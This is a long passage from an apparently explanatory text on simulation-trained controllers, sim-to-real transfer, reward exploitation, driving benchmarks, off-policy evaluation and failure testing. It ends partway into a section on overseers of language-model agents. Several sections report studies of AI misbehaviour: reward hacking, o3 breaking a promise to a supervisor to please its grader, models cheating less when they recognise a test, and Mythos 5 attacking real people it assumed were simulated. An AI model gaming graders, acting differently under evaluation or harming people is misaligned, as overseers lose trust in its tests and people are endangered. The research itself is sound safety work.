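k = (rise₁ − rise₂) / (0.2 (u₂ − u₁))

Suppose the hall warms by 0.36 °C at a command of 6 and by 0.08 °C at a command of 8. Then k is 0.28/0.4 = 0.7, the heat load is 6, and a command of 8.57 will hold the temperature steady. The same calculation works at both k = 0.5 and k = 2, although no single K worked at both.

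Noise makes k harder to estimate. If each reading has an independent error of 0.1 °C, the estimate from two such steps has a standard error of about 0.6, so the estimate is useless. The controller then needs a longer history or larger changes in its commands. A network with memory can learn to estimate k by training on randomised plants, without anyone writing the formula, because it gets more reward when it identifies the plant.

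Rapid motor adaptation, a method for walking robots, makes the identification explicit. During training, one network compresses the simulator's hidden parameters into a few numbers, which the policy receives as input. A second network then learns to predict those numbers from recent observations and actions. On the real robot, the second network replaces the first.

#### Teachers that see more than their students

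The simulator's hidden values, such as k, can also be used to train a teacher, which learns faster because it sees them. A student then learns to copy the teacher from ordinary observations. *To Distill or Decide?* studied how a student that can't see k commands a useless average of what the teacher would do for different values of k. Giving the student a memory solves part of this problem. But the teacher's behaviour may itself be wrong for the student. A teacher that sees k has no reason to vary its commands to find out what k is, so a student that only copies the teacher never learns to do this.

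Some trainers therefore train the student with a mixture of imitation and ordinary reward. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that learned to walk this way, with the balance between the two changing during training. Another solution is to give the hidden values only to the critic, the network that estimates how well the controller is doing. The trainer discards the critic before release.

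### When simulated data does harm

A trainer can add real data to the simulated data, but simply pooling the two is risky because there is usually more simulated data. Suppose ten real episodes indicate that the hall needs a command of 8.57, while 990 episodes from a gym with k at 1 indicate 6. The pooled average is 6.03, so the real data has almost no effect.

Liu, Neary and colleagues, in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, use the cheap simulator only to reduce noise. A policy gradient is the estimated direction in which to adjust the controller. In simplified form, their estimate is

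g = g_target − c (g_sim − m_sim)

The first term comes from a few episodes in the target environment, g_sim from corresponding simulated episodes, and m_sim from a very large number of simulated episodes. g_sim and m_sim are equal on average, so with a fixed c the bracket averages zero and adds no bias, however wrong the simulator is. If the target and simulated estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the best c reduces the variance to 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its original value, so ten episodes in the target environment give an estimate as precise as about 53 would without the simulator. If the correlation is 0.3, the variance only falls to 91%.

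Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, with a second simulator as the target. When data from the first simulator was neutral or helpful and the two simulators differed mildly or moderately, only their method consistently beat training on target data alone. Their method also lost the least performance when that data was harmful, while methods that relied heavily on the data failed much more severely.

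It also remained effective when the two environments had opposing rewards, because a strong negative correlation is as informative as a positive one and c can change sign. Other methods risk treating the simulator's data as if it came from the real plant.

### Landmark transfers

Three well-known controllers learned in simulation and then worked on demanding hardware, each with a different combination of these methods.

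In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. A conventional program worked out the moves, and a neural network with memory carried them out. The developers randomised friction, object size, delays and many other parameters, and an algorithm set the ranges. Training began with one fixed simulation. The algorithm widened a parameter's range whenever the network did well at the edge of it, and narrowed the range when the network did badly there.

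Training used the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience. In ten real-world trials, the best network completed 20% of the hardest scrambles, which need 26 face rotations, and 60% of those that need 15. It averaged about 27 successful moves before failing, compared with about two for a network trained on hand-picked ranges, but it had also trained for much longer. When the developers erased the network's memory during simulated runs, its performance dropped and then recovered, which suggests that it was working out how the hand and cube behaved during each run.

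In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained controllers for TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Each controller used 92 measurements to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The developers varied the simulated plasma's parameters within ranges based on earlier experiments and added sensor noise and delays. They ended an episode, with a penalty, whenever it entered conditions where they didn't trust the simulator. In the first demonstration, the typical error was 0.59% in the plasma current and 0.78 cm in the position of the plasma's edge. Another controller held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds.

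Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, relied more on fitting. In 2023 its developers trained it in simulation, flew it for about 50 seconds on the real course, and used data from those flights to model the simulator's errors in motion and sensing. They then continued training it in the corrected simulator. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races by colliding with the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by flying slower. It had not been trained to recover from a crash, which human pilots can often do.

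The drone's successors have flown outside the laboratory. In April 2025, one from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. It used a single camera, and its network sent commands directly to the motors.

Humanoid robots are now trained the same way. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training one network on thousands of simulated humanoids with different physical parameters, which walked on varied terrain and faced trips, slips and shoves. The simulator produced years of data in a few hours. Part of the reward was for imitating recorded human walking, because a robot rewarded only for staying upright and moving forward may develop an odd gait. On the real robot, a feedback loop corrects the motor torques thousands of times a second, which reduces the effect of errors in the simulator's model of the motors.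 Figure showed ten robots walking with the same network and no individual tuning, but published no failure rates.

The 2026 controllers for the DIII-D tokamak used models learned from past shots instead of a physics simulator, with the mixed results described earlier. Transfer to the real world is still uneven. For SimFoundry's robot arms, also from 2026, training on simulated demonstrations alone worked well for one task and failed completely for another.

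These experiments show that transfer can work on fast, unstable plants. They are weak evidence of how often it works, because developers rarely publish failed transfers and most of the numbers come from a handful of trials.

### How a controller exploits the simulator

A training algorithm looks for whatever scores well in the gym, including behaviour that works only because the gym is wrong. Suppose the hall's reward is −|T − 25| minus 0.2 points per unit of electricity. Engineers have measured the chiller's electricity use at commands between 4 and 8, and a curve fits those measurements well:

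electricity = 2.4u − 0.15u²

The curve gives 9 units at a command of 6 but only 7.2 at full power, because it bends downwards beyond the data. A controller that alternates between off and full power therefore seems to use only 3.6 units on average. The temperature swings between 24.4 and 25.6 °C, and the score is −1.32 per step, compared with −1.8 for a constant command of 6. If the real chiller draws 18 units at full power, the alternating controller uses 9 units on average, the same as the constant command, and its true score is −2.4. It also reduces comfort and wears out the chiller.

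A badly written reward has the same effect even when the physics is perfect. The standard example is a boat-racing game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored about 20% more than human players.

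Agents can learn an exploit even when it isn't the best strategy under the reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which simulated agents earned reward for keeping their needs satisfied and also had an easy action that reset those needs. The agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving the task, although solving it would have earned more. A shortcut that is easy to find early in training can keep an agent from discovering a better solution. Checking that the intended behaviour has the highest possible score is therefore not enough to rule out exploits.

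Exploitation usually leaves traces that a trainer can look for:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The gym score keeps rising, but results on the real plant or in a second simulator don't | The controller is adapting to this particular gym |
| The score is better than a hand calculation allows | An error in the physics or the scoring |
| Commands sit at their limits or alternate rapidly | A missing cost or an idealised actuator |
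| Commands or temperatures lie far outside the fitted log | The model is extrapolating |
| The score collapses when the simulator uses a shorter time step | A numerical error that the controller depends on |
| Reward rises while a separate measure of success doesn't | The reward itself |

One remedy is to penalise the controller for entering untrusted conditions, as the TCV team did. Another is to penalise sudden changes in the command, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe as common practice. Subtracting 0.01 times the squared change would lower the alternating controller's score by 1.44 points per step and make the constant command better again. Randomising the electricity curve would also help, as long as some of the curves rise at full power. If every version bends downwards, the exploit works in all of them and randomisation only reinforces it.

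### Language models that learn to please the grader

Unlike the boat, a language model can know that a program or another model is scoring it, and can reason about what will score well. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means taking unintended actions that score well. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would score well and acting on that. A model is reward-seeking without hacking if it considers faking its test results, decides that the grader would notice, and does the work properly. It behaves well until it expects the grader to be absent or easy to fool.

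Good behaviour during training can't distinguish the two kinds of model, since both do what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The more the copies differ in what they do, the more the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

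Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. With about 300 trials for each figure, the models broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
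| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The effect also appeared in neutral matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly favoured the grader over users or developers. The difference changed little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

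This is strong evidence about one training run, because the comparison changes only the model's beliefs, but it may not apply to every run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

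### What varied training favours

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

This could happen because a habit that helps in many tasks gets more practice than a trick that works in only one. If a trainer divides a fixed budget evenly among 100 tasks, the trick gets 1% of the practice, while a habit that helps in all of them, such as working out what the grader checks, can improve with every episode. How common the habit is at the start also matters. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, each batch strengthens a behaviour in proportion to its frequency times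 its average advantage. With equal advantages, a behaviour that appears in 20% of attempts gains 20 times as much per batch as one that appears in 1%.

*Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking becomes dominant if the training tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at first. The result depends on two assumptions: reasoning about reward gives better results on average, and it carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. The post warns against taking the details seriously, and a reader points out that the model leaves out any downside of the extra reasoning. The o3 results fit the hypothesis but don't test it, because they compare earlier and later versions from one run, not narrower and broader training.

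For a small cooling controller, the same tendency is the purpose of domain randomisation. Training keeps a gain of 1.5 because it works at every k, and discards a command tuned to one filter. Such a network has no concept of a grader, so reward-seeking is not a reason to randomise less.

The hypothesis matters more when the controller is a language model, and it suggests looking at what the trainer leaves constant. If the tasks, tools and users vary but one grader scores everything, that grader's preferences are the most reliable pattern in the training data. Using several graders with different flaws would make any single flaw less rewarding to learn, but the model would still have an incentive to work out which grader is present. Højmark and colleagues argue that widening the training distribution can't remove reward-seeking by itself, because a model that predicts every grader correctly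 scores as well as one that aims to do the task. Trainers can still keep one grader out of training and compare its scores with the others'. If the training graders' scores rise and the held-out grader's don't, the model is probably learning the training graders' flaws, though a model that correctly guesses what the held-out grader rewards would also pass this check.

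## Testing in closed loop before release

A training score measures how well a controller performs in the kinds of episodes it was trained on. Before release, engineers need evidence from situations it wasn't trained on. The easiest way to get some is an open-loop test, which compares the controller's actions with those in a log of the real plant. This test can't show whether the controller is safe, because the controller's actions don't affect its later inputs.

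Suppose the server hall's log comes from the feedback rule u = 6 + (T − 25), which kept the temperature between 24.7 and 25.3 °C. One candidate replacement always commands 6. Another reacts twice as strongly as the old rule, with u = 6 + 2(T − 25). At every recorded step, both candidates differ from the logged command by |T − 25|, so an open-loop test gives them identical scores. If a clogged filter then cuts the cooling efficiency k to 0.8, the fixed command lets the hall warm past 27 °C after 45 minutes. Under the stronger rule, the temperature settles at 25.75 °C, which is better than the 26.5 °C it would reach under the old rule.

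### Driving tests that disagree

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The study compared planners, which are controllers that choose a car's path for the next few seconds. nuPlan's open-loop test replays a recording and scores how closely the planner's eight-second path follows the human driver's. In its closed-loop tests, the planner drives for 15 seconds and loses points for collisions, slow progress, speeding and discomfort. The other cars either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car ahead of them. All scores run from 0 to 100.

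| Planner | Method | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small neural network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Neural network | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Neural network | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Neural network | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, plus a quick simulation of 15 possible paths | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules for following a lane and the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
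| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, plus learned corrections | 84 | 93 | 92 |

Across the first six planners, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the score in reactive traffic is −0.77. PDM-Open came first in open loop although its only inputs are the route and its own car's motion. In one closed-loop example, it extended its own small errors until the car left the road. Dauner and colleagues also tested a version without the route. Adding two seconds of the car's past motion to its input raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its score in reactive traffic from 51 to 38. The network had probably learned to continue whatever the car was already doing, including its mistakes.

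PDM-Hybrid is the clearest evidence that open-loop and closed-loop tests measure different things. nuPlan's simulated steering uses only the first two seconds of each planned path, and PDM-Hybrid corrects only the rest. It therefore drives just like PDM-Closed, yet its open-loop score is twice as high. When the corrections also covered the first two seconds, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell to 58.

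The closed-loop scores have flaws too. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan's own baseline results, warns that the reactive cars follow a model similar to IDM, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. That can't be the main reason for IDM's good result, since IDM scored almost the same in replayed traffic. PDM-Closed also had an advantage, because it chooses among its paths with a formula much like nuPlan's score. Dauner and colleagues add that replayed cars behave too aggressively, because they don't react to the car under test, and that reactive cars are too passive. Even the human driver's recorded path scores only 80 in reactive traffic, 12 points below PDM-Closed.

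### What newer driving benchmarks found

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Open-loop tests place the planner only in states that an expert reached, often penalise reasonable alternatives to the expert's choice, and usually leave out other drivers' reactions. Closed-loop results also depend on chance events and on simulator details that no log contains.

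Newer tests try to keep the speed of open-loop testing while measuring something closer to driving. NAVSIM takes one planned path from a real recording, simulates the car along it for four seconds, and calculates

score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

NC is 0 after a collision that is the car's fault, or 0.5 in some less serious cases, and DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC measures the time left before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress. An at-fault crash therefore makes the whole score 0, while a car that is otherwise perfect but makes only 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92.

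Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with reactive traffic on 220 simulated routes. The rank correlation was 0.90 for the eight planners with results on both. An older measure, distance from the human's path, predicted the closed-loop results much less well. A perfect correlation for this measure would be −1, since a smaller distance is better. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for seven planners, and the scores in their table give only −0.14.

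Despite a correlation of 0.90, some planners ranked differently in NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight planners and came third in NAVSIM, but only fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving and NAVSIM doesn't do so explicitly. If they are right, SafeDrive's lower rank in Bench2Drive is weak evidence about its safety. For the same reason, progress predicted the closed-loop score better (0.83) than avoiding collisions did (0.45). The planners' nearly identical collision scores also weakened the second correlation. An operator who cares mainly about collisions should compare collisions directly.

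Some of the other differences may be noise. The same planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and the top two planners were only 6 points apart. The scoring rules also matter. The planner Hydra-NeXt scored 65.9 under one set of Bench2Drive rules and 73.9 under another.

NAVSIM's second version adds a test of recovery, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) call pseudo-simulation in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Before testing any planner, they generate camera images from positions around where the human driver was after four seconds, up to two metres to either side and at various distances along the road. The planner first plans from the real images, then from each generated position. Results from positions close to the end of its first path count most. The final score multiplies the results of the two stages, so a planner that drives well from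 the human's position but can't recover from a small deviation scores badly.

Cao and colleagues compared this two-stage test with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners. Distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with the nuPlan score. The first simulated stage alone reached a correlation of 0.83, and both stages together reached 0.89 with about a sixth of the planner calls that a full closed-loop run needs. The second stage allows for only one round of deviation, so it can't show errors that build up over minutes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore describes the test as closer to closed loop, and reserves the term "closed-loop" for tests such as Bench2Drive.

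Open-loop tests are therefore useful for discarding weak candidates with little compute. They may work best for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues describe research at Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures within one family of networks, but not across different families. All these correlations are between simulated scores, so they don't show how any of the planners would do on a real road.

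### Estimating results from a log

Off-policy evaluation estimates the total reward that a new controller would have earned, rather than comparing actions. It uses logged episodes in which a behaviour policy chose the actions.

Importance sampling gives more weight to the logged runs that the new controller was more likely to produce. The weight of a run is

w = [π_new(a₀|s₀) / π_old(a₀|s₀)] × [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × …

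and the estimate is the average of w times the run's return. The plant's own probabilities would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel and nobody needs a model of the plant. The estimate is correct on average if the log contains the right action probabilities and the old policy sometimes took every action that the new controller would take.

The weights multiply over the steps of a run. Suppose the new controller always picks one action in each state, and the old policy picked that action half the time. Each matching step doubles the weight, and a single mismatch makes it zero. A 20-step run matches at every step with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Its weight is then 1,048,576. A log of 100,000 runs has a 91% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimated return is zero. If it contains one match, the estimate is more than ten times that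 run's return. If every run has a return of 1, reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 105 million runs.

The method works better when the two controllers are similar. If the old policy picks the new controller's action 99% of the time, 82% of 20-step runs match, and each match has a weight of only 1.22. But small differences add up over long runs. The hall controller that explores on 5% of steps picks its preferred command with probability 0.96, and the chance that it does so on all 288 steps of a day is about 1 in 128,000.

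Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. If only one run matches, the estimate is that run's return, which is at least a possible value but still rests on a single run. With no matching runs, the formula divides zero by zero.

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the product of weights by learning the new controller's value function from the log:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π_new(s′))

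Fitted Q evaluation uses the Q-learning update with the new controller's action in place of the best one. It then estimates the controller's value by averaging Q over the starting states, using the actions the controller would take there. This estimate varies much less than one from importance sampling, but it can be badly wrong where the log has gaps. In the earlier example, the log contained only action A, and the network started with a guess of 20 for action B, which shuts the plant down. For a controller that chooses B, fitted Q evaluation returns 20 when the true value is zero, and more data on A won't change that.

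A doubly robust estimate starts with the fitted value and uses the weighted data to correct it. For a single step, it is

Q(s, π_new(s)) + w (r − Q(s, a))

Suppose the new controller's action earns 0.5, the fitted value is 0.8, and the old policy took that action half the time. A matching step has a weight of 2 and gives 0.8 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.8) = 0.2. Any other step has a weight of zero and gives 0.8. The average is 0.5, which is right although the fitted value was wrong. The standard deviation is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for importance sampling alone. For longer runs, the algorithm applies the same correction at each step, working backwards from the end:

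V(t) = Q(s, π_new(s)) + w (r + γ V(t + 1) − Q(s, a))

The estimate is right on average if either the fitted values or the recorded probabilities are right, provided the log covers the new controller's actions. When it doesn't, every weight is zero and the estimate is just the uncorrected fitted value. Over long runs, the weights are multiplied together, so poor fitted values bring back much of the variance.

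Qin and colleagues tested weighted importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation on NeoRL's 52 tasks. They applied both methods to logs from a policy that had not supplied training data, then ran each candidate for 1,000 episodes to measure its true performance. On more than half of the tasks, the two estimates and the runs didn't agree on the best algorithm and policy. Some very poor policies received high estimates, and some policies of very different quality received almost the same one. This helps explain why CQL lost its lead over cloning when settings were chosen using recorded data. The researchers suspect that the methods fail because the logs cover too few states and actions. They suggest that future methods focus on ranking policies correctly, since choosing a policy doesn't require knowing its exact value.

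### A test procedure

In a gym, testers can simply run the controller and count what happens. The procedure needs to prevent them from choosing easy conditions or adjusting the standard after seeing the results:

1. Freeze the controller, and record its version and the gym's.
2. Write down what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable.
3. Use a hazard analysis to choose the conditions to test.
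4. Run scenarios held out from training, at the frequencies expected in service, to estimate the failure rate.
5. Search separately for conditions that make the controller fail.
6. After any change to the controller, repeat the test with new scenarios.

The held-out set in step 4 should also vary things that training kept fixed, such as the delay of the hall's thermometer. New random seeds alone are not enough if every scenario has the same kinds of faults as training.

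The last step matters because test data used to choose between controllers no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen one's failure rate. Suppose 20 controllers all fail on 1% of days, and the testers run each for 1,000 days. On average, the best of them will have fewer than five failures instead of the expected ten, purely by luck. Its failure rate will look half as high as it is, and the testers can correct the estimate only by running the controller on fresh scenarios.

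A hazard analysis starts from the harm and works back to its causes. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for control actions that would be unsafe, then for the conditions that could lead to them. It suits learned controllers, which can choose a dangerous action without any part of the system being broken. For the hall, the result might look like this:

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | What the test varies |
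|---|---|---|
| Cooling is too weak | Clogged filter or high heat load | k and the load, together |
| Cooling stays low while the hall warms | Thermometer sticks or reads low | Type, size and start of the fault |
| Cooling comes too late | Delayed readings | Delay, from zero to ten minutes |
| Cooling stops too soon | Controller restarts during a hot spell | Time of the restart |

Testing one fault at a time can miss failures caused by a combination of faults. A controller may handle a delay or a clogged filter alone but fail when both occur.

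### The stunt-driving test

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) applied a procedure of this kind to a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The controller sets a schedule of steering, pedal and gear commands, and the speed and heading at which to switch phases. Its developers had tuned it on dry asphalt from a single starting state and reported a success rate of 90.11%.

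To pass the new test, the car had to turn 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the controller was active. It also had to have almost stopped rotating and sliding during the last half second, so that normal driving could resume. The training objective had scored the final heading, collisions and jerkiness, but not whether the car had settled.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues used STPA to link possible failures to test parameters. They combined four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the manoeuvre, four speed thresholds, three heading thresholds, day or night, and three lengths of driving afterwards. They ran each of the 1,152 combinations once in the CARLA driving simulator. The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%) and met both criteria in 195 (16.9%).

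| Condition | Trials accepted |
|---|---|
| Start 0.5 seconds after placing the car | 0% |
| Start after 2.5 to 6.5 seconds | 17.0% to 27.1% |
| Clear or cloudy | 20.1% |
| Rain | 22.6% |
| Fog | 4.9% |
| Day | 16.8% |
| Night | 17.0% |

The drop from 90% to 17% exaggerates the problem. The speed and heading thresholds belong to the controller, so the grid tested 12 versions of it, six of which never passed. The best version passed 56% of its trials. None of those passes came from the half-second starts, in which the simulated car was probably still bouncing on its suspension. Excluding those starts, it passed 75%. The fog result is doubtful too, because the car was already rolling when those trials began. The 17% pass rate therefore describes only the chosen grid and doesn't estimate how often the controller would fail on real roads. But even 75% is well below the reported 90%, so the original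 test missed real weaknesses.

The results also show why testers need to define success precisely. The test software's own score accepted a final heading within 25 degrees of the target and counted movement after the controller had finished. The pair of thresholds it ranked best had a success rate of 54.2%, but no trial with that pair completed the turn under the stricter criteria. The controller typically handed back control at 158 degrees, and the car coasted the rest of the way. The software also rejected 73 acceptable trials because it registered collisions while the scene was resetting.

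The car then made two real J-turns in an empty car park, at a low speed that had looked promising in simulation. It turned by 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, so both runs were within the limit. But the simulated sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real one, and the simulated car leaned only about a tenth as much as the real car. A pass criterion based on this simulator can therefore cover heading but not rollover risk.

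### Searching for rare failures

Trying every combination soon becomes too slow, so testers can use earlier results to choose what to try next. Chandra Shekar and colleagues tested such a search by replaying their trials. The search starts at the extremes of each range. Wherever one setting passes and another fails, it tries the setting halfway between them. It then checks some central values and the settings around every pass. The search used 631 of the 1,152 trials and found 181 of the 195 passes.

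The search missed two small groups of passing settings surrounded by failures, which is harmless because nobody would rely on them. With a good controller, however, most settings pass, and the same kind of search could miss a small group of failures.

In stress testing, testers search for the worst conditions, for example by training a second agent to make the controller fail. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. To estimate the failure rate, testers can oversample dangerous conditions and correct for this with importance sampling. The p/q weights work as they do in training, but they apply to the conditions instead of the controller's actions.

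Suppose the hall's thermometer sticks on one day in 1,000 and the heat load is independently extreme on one day in 100. The controller fails on half of the days when both happen, or an average of once in 200,000 days. If the gym makes each condition occur on half of its days, 1,000 simulated days will contain about 125 failures. Each failure gets a weight of (0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.00004. The estimated failure rate is then 125 × 0.00004 / 1,000, or one in 200,000, with a standard error of about 8%. Without oversampling, the same precision would require about 29 million simulated days. Chandra Shekar and colleagues cite a study of simulated traffic in which trained adversarial vehicles similarly reduced the necessary testing by orders of magnitude.

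Oversampling saves test runs only if it targets the conditions in which failures occur. One failure on an ordinary day would have a weight of almost 4 and raise the estimated failure rate to about 1 in 250, and that estimate would be very uncertain. The calculation also needs the correct frequency of each condition in service. If hot weather raises the load and makes the thermometer stick, high load and a stuck thermometer may coincide ten times as often as the calculation assumes, which would make the true failure rate ten times as high.

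### How many clean days are enough

If a controller fails with probability p each day and the days are independent, the chance of n days without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n days without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the daily failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the same limit used earlier for a frozen controller. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 per simulated day therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free days. That many days would take 82 years in one real hall, but a little over eight hours in a gym that simulates a day in one second.

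Testers can plan to allow one failure, but this raises the total to about 47,400 days. They must decide this before the test starts, because the stated confidence no longer holds if they extend the test only after seeing a failure.

A controller also needs a failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 20,000 days, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 days without a failure. If it fails on average once in 100,000 days, the chance is 74%.

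The simulated days must be drawn independently from the conditions the claim covers. Running 30,000 days with the same 100 heat-load patterns gives little evidence of how the controller would handle a new one. More importantly, the result holds only for the gym's distribution of conditions and its model of the plant. Suppose the gym is accurate except that it omits a fault that occurs on one real day in 500. The controller might fail on all of those days, so the real failure rate could be as high as 1/10,000 + 1/500, or 21 times the limit that the test supported. Simulating more days would not reduce the 1/500 term, which depends on how well the gym matches the real plant.

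### Controllers that recognise the test

These calculations also assume that the controller behaves the same way in a test as in service. This assumption is less safe for a language model, which may infer that it is being tested, than for a small cooling network, which cannot.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model cheated from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tested only one added line in one unusual environment. If the effect is real, 30,000 clean episodes in an obvious test would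 be evidence only about behaviour in obvious tests. Running the same scenarios with and without such cues at least measures how much the behaviour depends on them.

A model can also mistake real events for a simulation. During a security evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

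## A worked case: controllers that oversee language-model agents

A language-model agent works in steps, such as reading a file, calling a tool or changing a database record. Some developers add a small program that reads the run's log after each step and decides whether the agent may continue. This program is a controller like the one in the server hall, and its plant consists of the agent, its tools and its task.

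| Part | Server hall | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Temperature | The run so far: step number, last action, errors, the agent's stated confidence |
| Actions | Cooling command | Continue, check, hand over to a stronger model or a person, stop |
| Reward | Closeness to 25 °C | Result of the task, minus the cost of steps and interventions |
| Safety cost | Steps above 27 °C | Irreversible actions without permission |
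| Gym | Temperature equation | A copy of the task that can restart from any step |

The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) counts nine systems that learn how to intervene and six that follow rules or thresholds. Almost none of the reviewed work addresses what a learned overseer should be allowed to do.

### Two runs with the same risk

An overseer usually estimates the probability that the agent will fail and intervenes when the estimate passes a threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that this probability is the wrong quantity to predict. They score a run 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 if the overseer stops it, then subtract 0.01 per step and 0.05 for a handover.

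Suppose two runs each have ten steps left, and the agent has an 82% chance of failing in both. In run A, the agent is looking for a mug in the wrong cupboards, and a stronger model would have a 90% chance of succeeding. In run B, the agent has done something irreversible, and the stronger model would have only a 5% chance.

| Action | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.18 − 0.82 − 0.10 = −0.74 | −0.74 |
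| Hand over | 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.65 | 0.05 − 0.95 − 0.15 = −1.05 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

The overseer should hand over to the stronger model in run A and stop in run B, which gives an average of about 0.33 if the runs are equally common. Both runs have the same failure score, 82%, so a threshold on that score has to treat them alike. The best it can do is stop both, for an average of 0. A more accurate score would not help, because 82% is already correct for both runs. With these numbers, handing over is better than stopping only if the stronger model has more than a 57.5% chance of success, and the failure score does not estimate that chance.

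Such pairs were common in the tests that Zhang and colleagues ran in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At decision points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best action 46% of the time and stopping was best 48% of the time. Recalibrating the agent's stated confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change the quality of the overseer's decisions.

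An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

change = p r − (1 − p) d

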